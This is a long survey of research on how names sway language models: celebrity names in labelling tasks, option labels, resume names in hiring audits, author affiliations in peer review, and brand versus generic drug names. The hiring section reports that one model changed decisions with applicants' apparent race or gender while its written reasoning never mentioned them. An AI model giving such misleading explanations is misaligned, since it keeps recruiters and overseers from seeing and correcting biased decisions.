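On texts that indicated gender through pronouns, the reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy in labeling gender from 85.9% to 77.7%, partly because the model more often answered "cannot determine" even when the pronoun made the gender clear. Masking the names raised accuracy to 100% for all three models, because they relied on the pronouns when there was no name to interpret.

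The reminder would also be false for many documents outside the experiment, because many real documents that mention Sheryl Crow are about the singer. An instruction to label only what the document states would avoid this problem, but the original prompt already contained one and GPT-5.6 Luna did not always follow it. Masking doesn't require a false statement, but it depends on finding every name.

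The researchers also ran each item with and without the name and used the answer given without the name whenever the two differed. This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's overall accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9% but required twice as many queries. The rate of disagreement was 12.5% for this model and 1.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Evaluators can use this rate to see how much the names matter before labelling any data by hand.

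### Option names that contradict their descriptions

Some models follow a name even when it conflicts with the stated facts. The clearest evidence comes from typed decision models, small models that choose among options supplied by the user instead of writing a reply. Each option has a short name and a description. For example, a company sorting customer messages might define "billing" as "invoices, payments and refunds". These names refer to categories rather than people or products, but they can conflict with their descriptions in the same way.

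*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) tested Laya, a model with 421 million parameters, on 951 artificial questions. It moved each option's name onto the next option's description. Suppose the options are "billing", "technical" and "other". After the swap, the description about invoices and refunds is named "other", and the description of technical problems is named "billing". If a customer asks for a refund, a model that follows the descriptions chooses "other", and one that follows the names chooses "billing".

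The released version of Laya followed the name on 52.7% of questions and the description on 29.8%. Khan and colleagues also trained several versions of their own. Ordinary training on similar questions improved accuracy but did not reduce the reliance on names. The researchers then added copies of some training questions with changed names, always basing the correct answer on the description.

| Version of Laya | Correct with original names | Follows description after swap | Follows name after swap |
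|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 69.9% | 29.8% | 52.7% |
| Ordinary training | 86.4% | 33.1% | 58.8% |
| Added copies with neutral names only | 85.7% | 41.0% | 51.6% |
| Added copies with misplaced names only | 88.0% | 87.2% | 6.8% |
| Added copies of both kinds | 87.5% | 82.0% | 10.9% |

Neutral names such as letters and numbers barely helped. A likely reason is that the model learned to use descriptions when the names meant nothing, but was never penalized for trusting a meaningful name, as it was when names were misplaced. The improvement carried over only partly to new sets of options. In a pair of models trained on two of the four sets, the added copies cut name-following from 53.7% to 9.2% on those sets and from 68.2% to 27.3% on the two unfamiliar ones.

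The version of the model trained on both kinds of copies was still influenced by names, but the descriptions outweighed them. When Khan and colleagues blocked the internal connections that carry information from an option's description to the place where the model scores that option, the share of answers that followed the name rose from 11.2% to 55.9% on a 320-question sample.

With the original names, a model can reach the right answer from either the name or the description. Deleting every description lowered the ordinarily trained version's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, and replacing the names with letters lowered it by 1.2. Readers therefore can't tell from its score of 86.4% that it would follow the name in most cases where the name and description conflict. The same problem arises whenever a famous entity also has the better facts, because a model can score well by either weighing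 the facts or recalling the reputation.

Whether a model falls back on a name depends on what the name means. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, swapped the names of two options and counted how often a model switched to a different description. Laya switched on 76.9% of questions when the names were "yes" and "no", but on only 6.5% when they were "0" and "1". Random strings gave a similarly low rate. Jev, a commercial model of the same type, switched on 32.5% of questions with "yes" and "no" and 2.1% with "0" and "1".

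Keeping the names out of the input can remove the effect. When Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) did this with three versions of Laya in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, the models' answers stayed exactly the same whatever the names were. They also added the names to the input of VON, which normally receives only the descriptions, and its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 22.8% when names and descriptions conflicted. Ordinary language models also showed the effect when Azizi and colleagues used them to score the option names, so it is not limited to typed decision models.

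### Familiar names in reasoning and conversation

The MemoReason experiment by Tighidet and colleagues suggests that a familiar name can affect a model's answer even when the name doesn't supply the answer. On the experiment's fictitious texts, accuracy fell most on questions that required inference without arithmetic or dates, by 7.4 to 15.7 percentage points depending on the model. On arithmetic questions, it fell by 1.4 to 7.2 points.

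Some questions asked for information missing from the text, like the texts about celebrities that omitted the relevant information. If models filled such gaps from memory, they should have declined to answer more often once the entities were fictitious. On the reasoning questions of this kind, the change in correct refusals ranged from a 5.5-point drop to a 4.2-point rise, with no consistent direction across the nine models. GPT-5.6 Luna's tendency to fill gaps does not seem to be general.

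Tighidet and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the entities with fictitious ones. Accuracy fell as the share of fictitious entities rose to about half, then partly recovered when they replaced the rest. Texts that mix real names with invented facts seem to be harder for models than fully invented ones. A conflict between a text and memorized facts can therefore hurt a model's reasoning even if the model never outputs those facts, which the simple labelling task with celebrities would not have shown.

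More reasoning did not close the gap between real and fictitious texts. GPT-OSS-20B's gap was 3.1 points at the lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at the highest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest accuracy of the nine models, but its error rate still rose from 4.3% to 7.7%.

Character names can also be cues. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models understand insults disguised as politeness in the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. In one scene, a consort congratulates a pregnant rival on conceiving within days, which hints that the Emperor may not be the father. Kang and colleagues renamed the characters in 508 multiple-choice questions, using two sets of names, but kept their ranks, relationships and dialogue.

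Qwen3.8-Max fell from 67.9% to an average of 58.2%, with nearly the same result under both sets of new names. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8-27B and the small model Qwen3-8B each lost between 3.5 and 3.9 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results under the two sets differed by 3.1 points, so the choice of new names mattered almost as much as the renaming itself. Because the dialogue remained, a model could still recognize a famous scene from it. The drops therefore show how much the names contributed rather than everything the models remembered about the drama.

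Kang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B on expert interpretations of the drama that used the original character names. Changing the names did not lower its score, which was 63.4% with the original names and 64.1% with the new ones.

In conversation, removing names can make a model rely more on the facts it is given. Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane (2025), in *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*, gave models a conversation and a fact to use in the next reply, such as who wrote *Game of Thrones*. They tested about 37,000 turns with the original names and with labels such as "Person1", and scored whether each reply contained the supplied answer.

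The labels raised the scores of the two 7-billion-parameter models by 0.3 and 1.5 points. Four models with 14 or 32 billion parameters gained 3.6 to 5.0 points, and QwQ, a stronger reasoning model, gained 6.0. Ratings of how natural the replies sounded fell by up to 3.5 points, while ratings of coherence fell by less than one. A more detailed prompt also helped, raising the smallest DeepSeek model's score by 3.1 points, far more than the labels did. The labels helped the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model more than the prompt did.

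Some of this gain may come from the scoring, which counts words shared with the expected answer. A reply that calls Robert Downey Jr. "RDJ" could lose credit even though it uses the right fact, while "Person1" has no nickname that could cause the same mismatch. The gain is therefore an uncertain measure of how much the models had been relying on memory.

### Missing evidence, task, size or training

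Missing evidence explains the difference within one model. GPT-5.6 Luna was given the same celebrity names and questions in both conditions, and took shortcuts only when the text lacked the relevant evidence. Missing evidence cannot explain why two other models took no shortcuts.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the celebrity texts and Laya comes from the difference in task. In the celebrity texts, the model remembered a misleading fact, but the prompt contained the correct one as a direct answer to the question. In Laya's case, the misleading name was also in the prompt, attached to the option the model had to score, so a model that always preferred the prompt to its memory could still fail. Names have more room to influence ratings and reasoning questions, because no single phrase in the text settles them. Finding no name effect in a fact-finding task therefore doesn't rule one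 out in a rating, or in a choice between similar products where a brand name can break the tie.

The effect of model size is harder to assess. Laya is much smaller than the commercial models that followed contradictory text perfectly, but it also differs from them in design and purpose. In other tests, more capable models did not rely less on names. Qwen3.8-Max scored highest with the original character names and lost the most without them, and larger models gained more from anonymized conversations than the smallest ones did. This may be because larger models know more about each name.

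The evidence for training is the strongest, because Khan and colleagues kept the model and the original training questions the same and added only renamed copies. Their result applies to a small model choosing among written options. Researchers could test whether the same approach also keeps a large model from relying on what it remembers about a name. They would train it on texts that give famous names to ordinary people, with "cannot determine" as the right answer when the text leaves out the necessary facts.

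## What happens in hiring and peer review when the name is changed or removed?

From the name on most resumes, a model can infer little beyond the applicant's likely gender and ethnicity, and an employer would usually want neither to affect the result. In most audits of hiring models, researchers change the name and compare the decisions. In a few, they also remove it, which can show whether a gap between two groups comes from the model favoring one or penalizing the other.

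### Changing the name on a resume

Gao and colleagues asked 14 models whether to call back applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applicants came in pairs that differed only in name, and each model judged the two separately. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favored White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points.

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored Black-sounding names over White-sounding ones, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of these gaps are no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The other four models showed no significant gap.

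| Model | "Yes" only to White-sounding name | "Yes" only to Black-sounding name | Gap in points (positive favors White-sounding names) | Share of pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
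| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |

A model with a small gap may still be influenced by names. GPT-oss-120b has almost no gap, yet its two decisions differed in 11.7% of pairs, five times the rate for Gemma-4-31B, which has a significant gap. Some of these differences are probably random, because a model can answer the same prompt differently even at zero temperature. The study has no repeat runs, so we can't tell how many are random.

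The pattern for gender is similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models favored women, with the largest gap, 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they tried to train prejudice out of their models. This is plausible, but only one model in the audit predates 2024. Release date also predicts bias poorly within Meta's Llama family, where the racial gap was 3.01 points for one model and 0.16 for a larger one released four months later.

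The audit compares one name with another but includes no version without a name, so it cannot show whether Llama-3.1-8B favors applicants with Black-sounding names, penalizes those with White-sounding names, or does both.

### Removing the name

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 American resumes to the standard Japanese format. They presented each under 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the surname Sato, and also included a nameless version. Five models scored the applicants from 1 to 10. Female names raised the score by 0.16 points on average. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and not significant in Llama 3.3 70B.

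Telling the models to disregard the applicant's name and gender made little difference. The estimated reduction was 0.023 points, with an interval from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021, so the instruction could have removed about two-fifths of the effect or none of it. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording of the instruction.

They then used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a program that detects personal data, to replace every name with a tag marking it as a private person's. The advantage of female names fell from 0.139 points to 0.004. The design guaranteed this result, because the male and female prompts were identical once the names were removed, and any remaining gap was noise. The models gave different scores to identical prompts 17% of the time even at zero temperature, which is a reason to suspect noise in GPT-oss-120b's hiring decisions too.

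Comparing the named and nameless versions can show whether the gap between female and male names comes from a bonus or a penalty, which changing one name to another cannot. On the usual reading of the researchers' statistical model, applicants with male names scored within 0.004 points of nameless ones, so the gap seems to come from a bonus for female names, not a penalty for male ones.

GPT-4o, the model with the strongest preference for female names, refused 42% of requests that contained the privacy tag, so the nameless results cover only the other four models. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute the refusals to a conflict with GPT-4o's safety filter. An ordinary placeholder such as "Applicant A" might cause fewer refusals, but they did not test one.

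In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) removed one gender cue and left another. He had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for benefits such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place. Each person's document began with a name and a line stating their gender. He gave the models every pair of documents twice, with the names and genders swapped, so that differences in document quality cancelled out.

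The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. When Rozado deleted the gender line but kept the names, the figure fell to 54.1%. The line therefore accounted for 2.3 of the 6.4 points above an even split, and the names alone produced the other 4.1. In a parallel experiment on ethnicity, a very small difference disappeared when he deleted the ethnicity line but kept the names.

The models chose the first candidate 57.2% of the time, so order mattered slightly more than gender. When being chosen was bad, as with a layoff or an eviction, the models no longer preferred women and picked men 51.3% of the time.

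Rozado required models to pick one of two people, and *Beyond the Name* (2026) warns that such forced choices can distort an audit. Rozado cites an earlier study in which models treated men and women more equally when assessing resumes one at a time. An employer who ranks candidates side by side may therefore see a larger name effect than one who scores each resume separately.

Removing names does not make average scores equal across groups. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) gave models about 10,000 real applications without names or locations. GPT-4o scored 76.6% of Asian applicants at or above the median, but only 59.3% of Native American applicants. Names cannot have caused these gaps. The gaps may reflect real differences between the resumes, or the models may be responding to details such as languages and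 hobbies. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found that models can still infer ethnicity and gender from such details. Anzenberg and colleagues work for a company that sells hiring software, and its product did best in their comparison.

### Names that affect a summary without appearing in it

Some employers have a model summarize resumes for a recruiter or another model to read. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied nearly a million such summaries. They gave four models artificial resumes under names that suggested eight combinations of race and gender. The prompt asked for three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job, all without gendered pronouns. The models left out the applicant's first name 99.6% of the time and never included the surname.

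The factual sentences stayed largely the same whatever the name, but the last sentence sometimes changed. Llama-3.1-8B described one candidate for chief executive as having "the ability to direct staff" when the name suggested an Asian woman. When the name suggested a Black man, the model described the same candidate's experience as "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability". Software scored how strongly each sentence presented the candidate as taking charge, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave the first 0.08 and the second 0.90.

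Nghiem and colleagues then had models rate applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini read the original resumes with names, some racial groups scored consistently higher than others. When it read only the last sentence of summaries written by Gemma, no group had a significant advantage. But with only that sentence, the eight scores for the same resume differed by at least two points in 14.0% of cases, compared with 5.4% for the original resumes and 5.9% for the full summaries.

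An audit that compares only group averages would miss this instability, but much of it is not specific to names. Of the cases in which a new name greatly changed the tone of the last sentence, 72% to 88% also changed greatly when the model ran twice with the same name. An employer could therefore find most of the unstable cases by running each resume twice, without knowing anyone's race or gender.

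When a model summarizes a resume, the applicant's name may affect the wording, even if the recruiter reads only the summary and never sees the name. To prevent this, the employer has to remove the name before the model reads the resume.

### Realistic prompts and changes inside the model

Telling a model not to discriminate can work in a simple test but fail in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried four such instructions on resumes with changed names. The gaps in interview rates were close to zero when the prompt contained little else. When the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points, in favor of Black applicants.

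GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included a description of Meta. The gap disappeared when commercial models reasoned before answering, but returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black over White applicants and women over men, as in most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested.

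The Japanese prompts also named a company and described the job, which may be why the neutrality instruction did so little there.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 resumes when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either, so a recruiter who checked the explanations would have found only neutral-sounding reasons.

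Karvonen and Marks also tried to make the models themselves less sensitive to race and gender. The researchers averaged a model's internal numbers over texts about White people and over texts about Black people, and used the difference to find a direction that tracks race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. As the model read a resume, they moved its internal numbers to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction:

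v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original list of numbers, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v · u measures how far v lies along that direction, b is the midpoint, and v′ is the edited list. The edit moves v along u to the midpoint, whether it started on the White side or the Black side, and leaves the rest of v unchanged. The researchers applied the edit in every layer and to every token.

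The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1. The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. It still worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni network, which would remain on the resume after an employer removed the name. However, it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which employers using a commercial model do not normally have.

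### Anonymous resumes and human recruiters

Removing names can hurt the people it is meant to help. France passed a law in 2006 requiring anonymous job applications but never enforced it. The government instead ran a trial, which Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) evaluated in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*. The public employment service chose suitable applicants for each job, then randomly decided whether to send the firm ordinary or anonymous resumes.

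The anonymous resumes left out the applicant's name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children, according to *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by the poverty research center J-PAL. The trial therefore measured the effect of hiding all these details together. Minority candidates were immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighborhoods, as J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* explains.

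In the trial, firms interviewed minority candidates at a rate 2.4 percentage points lower than other candidates when resumes were ordinary, and 13 points lower when they were anonymous. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. *Anonymous CVs don't work*, a news report on the trial in The Connexion, reports that a minority candidate's chance of an interview fell from one in ten to one in 22, while other candidates' chances rose from one in eight to one in six.

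Behaghel and colleagues give two explanations, both based on participation being voluntary (62% of invited firms agreed). First, the firms that took part had been more likely to interview and hire minority candidates than those that declined, and anonymity made it harder for them to keep doing so. Second, more prejudiced firms were more likely to stay out. The result is therefore compatible with the Boston and Chicago audit, in which employers favored White-sounding names.

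Anonymity also removed context. For example, recruiters at the participating firms had given less weight to a break in employment when the applicant belonged to a minority. Without the name and address, they may have judged the break more harshly. The Connexion reports a similar suggestion that recruiters may excuse mistakes in French when they see a foreign name.

The trial did make recruiters less inclined to favor candidates of their own sex, and young recruiters less inclined to favor young candidates. The government still abandoned the policy in 2015.

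Aslund and Skans (2012) found in *Do Anonymous Job Application Procedures Level the Playing Field?* that anonymous applications in Sweden increased the chances of an interview for both women and people of non-Western origin. But only women received more job offers. Ethnic minorities were at the same disadvantage in offers as with ordinary applications. Recruiters learn who the applicants are at the interview, so anonymity may only have delayed discrimination against minorities.

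The French result suggests that removing names could hurt minority applicants if a model favors them. Llama-3.1-8B gives applicants with Black-sounding names a 3-point advantage when names are visible, and removing the names would end it. With GPT-3.5-turbo, removing names would help these applicants. An employer therefore needs to know which group a model favors before predicting who would gain from anonymity.

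None of the model audits above tested whether models make allowances for a weak point when the name suggests a disadvantage, as the French recruiters did. An evaluator could test this by adding a break in employment to half the resumes under each set of names and measuring whether the effect of the break depends on the name.

### Authors and affiliations in peer review

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how an author's name and institution affect GPT-4o-mini's judgments when it acts as both editor and reviewer. The researchers attributed each of ten published papers to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or a less prestigious public university in the same state, and also tested a version that named no author. The model could initially identify who wrote six of the papers, so the researchers altered the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

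A less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. It also raised the reviewer's rejection rate by 0.5 percentage points, though that result was barely significant. The authors' gender and race changed average scores by 0.3% or less. Gender mattered more in combination with prestige. Relative to men at the same kind of university, women fared worse at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, by 1.6 percentage points in rejection rate.

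Naming an author lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points. Because the penalty for a less prestigious university was only 0.5 points, even authors at those universities seem to have done better than anonymous ones. The model may simply favor papers with an author line. The comparison with anonymous papers is less secure than the one between universities because only 500 of the 80,500 reviewer recommendations came from the anonymous version, so a difference of 1.7 points amounts to eight or nine recommendations.

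Howell and colleagues recommend hiding authors' identities from models. On these figures, that would remove the advantage of a prestigious university but slightly increase rejections for everyone. All the papers had appeared in a leading journal, so few were at risk of rejection in any version. An affiliation might matter more for a borderline paper.

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested nine models on 252 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them. All nine models favored authors from highly ranked institutions more often than authors from lower-ranked ones, but most ratings did not change with the institution. On the accepted papers, for example, Ministral 8B favored the higher-ranked institution in 4.3% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 1.5%, and gave equal ratings in the rest.

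Those ratings were whole numbers from 1 to 10. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated an average rating from the probability that the model assigned to each number. By this measure, Ministral 8B favored the higher-ranked institution in 68.6% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 26.6%. The researchers call this a hidden bias. The percentages show a consistent direction but not the size of the preference, because a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a full point.

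For four models, the researchers also compared papers that had an affiliation with the same papers without any author details. They used the conference's acceptance rate to turn ratings into decisions.

| Model | Accepted → rejected, higher-ranked institution | Rejected → accepted, higher-ranked institution | Accepted → rejected, lower-ranked institution | Rejected → accepted, lower-ranked institution |
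|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 19.0% | 7.1% | 23.0% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek Qwen 32B | 17.5% | 6.3% | 23.8% | 3.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 3.2% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10.3% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 10.3% |

All four models favored papers from higher-ranked institutions over those from lower-ranked ones. But adding any affiliation usually hurt a paper with the two DeepSeek models and helped with QwQ, while with Gemini it helped or hurt depending on the institution. A paper without author details is therefore not a neutral midpoint between the two groups of institutions.

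The comparison also mixes prestige with nationality. The higher-ranked group includes MIT and Cambridge, and the lower-ranked group includes universities in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. The authors' names matched the university's country, so the names changed along with the affiliation. Howell and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing universities in the same state and using the same 40 names at each one. The smaller effect they found is better evidence about prestige alone, though it comes from only one model.

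### An institution as a label and a property

In a hiring audit, the applicant's university is usually a property because it is a fact about their education, so Gao and colleagues kept it the same within each pair. In the peer-review audits, the university is part of the author's identity, so researchers change it while keeping the paper the same. Whether the university's effect is a bias depends on what the reviewer is supposed to judge.

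Howell and colleagues argue that the effect is a bias because the text is identical, so the affiliation adds no information about the work. The affiliation is uninformative within the experiment, where the researchers assigned it at random, but the model's input doesn't show that. A reviewer usually can't inspect the laboratory or repeat the measurements, and an institution's name may be evidence about equipment, training or care. One review generated by Gemini included the comment that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints".

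Howell and colleagues also consider a defense based on scarcity, in which an editor with limited space favors authors who seem likely to produce stronger work. They reply that the model judged each paper alone, with no limit on how many it could accept. This answers the scarcity argument but not the argument from missing evidence.

Even if reviewers are allowed to use an affiliation as evidence, their beliefs about it should be accurate. Howell and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano invent 8,000 CVs for the same authors. The CVs listed tenure far more often for authors at Harvard and Stanford, although in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. A different model wrote the reviews, so the CVs are only indirect evidence of the reviewing model's assumptions.

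An author's record is closer to a property than an affiliation is, because it describes what the author has done. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that all nine models tended to rate a paper higher when its author had 100 publications at leading venues than when the author had none. But a record is a fact about the author rather than the paper, so a journal that wants reviewers to judge only the text would have to hide it too.

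If a model uses an affiliation as a substitute for missing evidence, as buyers can use a brand name, the affiliation should have less effect when every version of a paper states that an independent laboratory has reproduced the results. If the gap between the universities stays the same, the model is probably responding to something else about the name.

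## Do medical answers depend on drug, disease and patient names?

Drug names allow an unusually clean name test. Advil and ibuprofen are the same substance, so an evaluator can swap the names without changing any medical fact about the drug. Both names are real, and the model may well know both. If its answer changes with the name, it has failed to apply what it knows about the drug under one name when given the other.

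Generic and brand names still don't carry the same information. Global Health NOW's *why do prescription drugs have such crazy names* (2024) explains that a drug's generic name has to include a stem that indicates what the drug does or contains. The "profen" in ibuprofen marks it as an anti-inflammatory painkiller, like ketoprofen. Pharmacists learn to read a drug's class from the last letters of its generic name, according to Australian Pharmacist's *The Y to Z’s of drug names*. "Advil" has no such stem, so replacing "ibuprofen" with "Advil" makes the question slightly harder for anyone who relies on the stem.

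### Brand names in exam questions

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, replaced generic drug names with brand names in two collections of multiple-choice medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. They took the names from a US government database that links 2,271 generic names to 6,961 brands. After several rounds of filtering, a physician chose one brand for each remaining drug. Two physicians then read the altered questions and removed those where the new name changed the meaning. For example, some brands exist only as creams, so they make no sense in a question about an intravenous drug. The final test had 726 questions.

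Of the 23 models, 21 scored lower with brand names, and the average loss was about 4 percentage points.

| Model | MedQA, original | MedQA, brand names | MedMCQA, original | MedMCQA, brand names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 88.4% | 90.5% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.7% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 79.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.1% | 72.8% | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 58.5% | 53.4% | 72.4% | 60.3% |
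| Gemini 1 Pro | 70.6% | 73.0% | 68.1% | 73.9% |

GPT-4o's loss is 21 questions out of 726. The agreement among models is more convincing than any single result, but they all answered the same questions, so a few badly converted ones would have lowered every score. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 97%, well above the stronger GPT-4, an odd result that casts some doubt on the figures for commercial models.

When Gallifant and colleagues asked the larger models to match brand names with generic names, most answered more than 97% of the questions correctly. However, the models did not always apply these matches in longer questions.

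One explanation is that the models had memorized the exam questions, and a new drug name disrupted their recall. Gallifant and colleagues searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for short sequences from the questions and found matches for 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of the MedMCQA ones. Test material was therefore widely available to models, but memorization doesn't explain the losses well, because accuracy fell more on MedMCQA, which overlapped less. Perhaps a model trained on a question often enough can still recall the answer when one word changes. The overlap may also be overstated, because exam questions share stock phrases and a match of eight tokens is enough to count.

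Two versions of Llama-3-8B with additional medical training give better evidence of memorization. They scored 80% and 85% on the original questions, compared with 60% for the ordinary version. With brand names, their scores fell by 14 and 15 points, while the ordinary version's fell by 7. Part of their gain from the extra training seems to have come from familiarity with the tests.

Brand names are also much rarer than generic names in training text. In Dolma, the median generic name occurs 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. A model could therefore lose accuracy on brand names without having memorized any exam questions. Comparing common brands with rare ones, or writing questions that no model has seen, would help separate the effect of rarity from that of memorization.

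### Drug names outside exams

In *Reliability of large language model knowledge*, the same group (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o on cancer drugs. They gave each model pairs of brand and generic names and asked it to assign words such as "effective" and "ineffective". For GPT-3.5-turbo, the odds of calling a drug effective were 1.43 times as high under its brand name as under its generic name, and the odds of calling it free of side effects were 1.76 times as high. The two GPT-4 models showed no significant difference in most comparisons.

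When the models described each drug in their own words, the preference for brand names reversed. Software rated the tone of the descriptions from 0 (negative) to 2 (positive). GPT-3.5-turbo's descriptions averaged 0.67 under brand names and 0.95 under generic names, and GPT-4o's averaged 0.93 and 1.00. Because a model can favor brand names in one task and generic names in another, an evaluator should test the task that users will give it.

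The models did equally well with both kinds of name when asked which drugs interact dangerously, but no model scored above 26% on the four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. The result is therefore uninformative about whether names affect accuracy. The results of a harder task, on which the models did have some skill, are more reassuring. The models rated how likely it was that immunotherapy had caused a patient's symptom in 2,438 invented cases, and the type of name made little difference.

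All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones. The underlying problem, failing to apply a fact the model can recall, also appears in *When helpfulness backfires*, which used 50 requests that make sense only if a drug's brand and generic names refer to different substances. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all of them, although they could match the names almost perfectly. Llama3-70B refused 21. The compliance may reflect a tendency to go along with requests rather than confusion about the drugs.

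Which name current models use still depends on the reader. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) collected mental health advice that models gave to clinicians, caregivers and patients. Among answers that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline, 16.5% of those to clinicians and 35.3% of those to patients used the brand name Zoloft, alone or with the generic name. For aripiprazole (Abilify), the shares were 13.4% and 36.7%. The comparison was exploratory and covered only three drugs. If patients use brand names more than doctors do, as Gallifant and colleagues expect, a model that is less accurate with brand names would serve patients worse.

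A single replacement name for each drug may also be unrepresentative. *ColdDDI* (2026) has a better design for predicting drug interactions. It uses up to three alternative names for both drugs in a pair and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged.

### Reading a drug's class from its ending

A model that has never encountered a drug can still guess its class from its generic name. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented drugs in *What's in a Name? Morphological Shortcuts by LLMs in Pharmacology*. They attached meaningless beginnings to real endings from a list kept by the American Medical Association, so the antibiotic ampicillin became "dimicillin". They also made entirely meaningless names, such as "dimiglimto".

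Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, were asked "What is dimicillin?", an invented drug, and chose among four answers. One was the definition suggested by the name's ending, two were definitions of unrelated drugs, and one said no such drug exists. Real drug-name endings consistently moved the models towards the suggested definition, and the effect was stronger in larger models. When asked whether the invented drug worked for a condition, models often answered as if it were real. Two small models with medical training did so even for many fully meaningless names. Models also accepted "tablecillin" as a plausible drug.

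Choosing the suggested definition isn't always a mistake, because drug names are designed to let people infer a drug's class, and a new drug ending in "-cillin" could reach the market after a model's training. A careful pharmacist would say that dimicillin sounds like an antibiotic but that they don't know it. The models err when they go further and treat an invented drug as real. Of 70 responses that did so, 79% contained claims that the researchers could trace to real drugs, and most responses of this kind expressed no doubt.

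Mo and colleagues then asked how much models depend on endings when the drug is real. For each of 653 drugs, they replaced the beginning, the ending or both with meaningless strings, and recorded the probability the model gave to the right answer. The contribution of the ending is

ending score = (p_ending − p_none) / (p_full − p_none)

Here p_full is the probability with the real name, p_ending with only the ending left, and p_none with both parts replaced. Suppose, for illustration, that these are 90%, 70% and 20%. The ending alone accounts for 50 of the 70 percentage points between p_none and p_full, so its score is 0.71. If the beginning alone raises the probability from 20% to 25%, its score is 0.07. The remaining 15 points, a score of 0.21, come from the two parts together, which Mo and colleagues interpret as knowledge of the specific drug. They averaged each score over ten sets of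 meaningless strings and classified a drug by its highest score, provided that score was at least 0.1 above the next highest.

| Model and task | Full name matters most | Ending matters most | Real name barely differs from a meaningless one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, choosing a definition | 18% | 18% | 59% |
| Olmo 3 7B, judging a treatment | 26% | 12% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, choosing a definition | 24% | 32% | 38% |
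| Qwen2.5 7B, judging a treatment | 29% | 17% | 40% |
| Meditron3 7B, choosing a definition | 23% | 31% | 37% |
| Meditron3 7B, judging a treatment | 15% | 6% | 73% |

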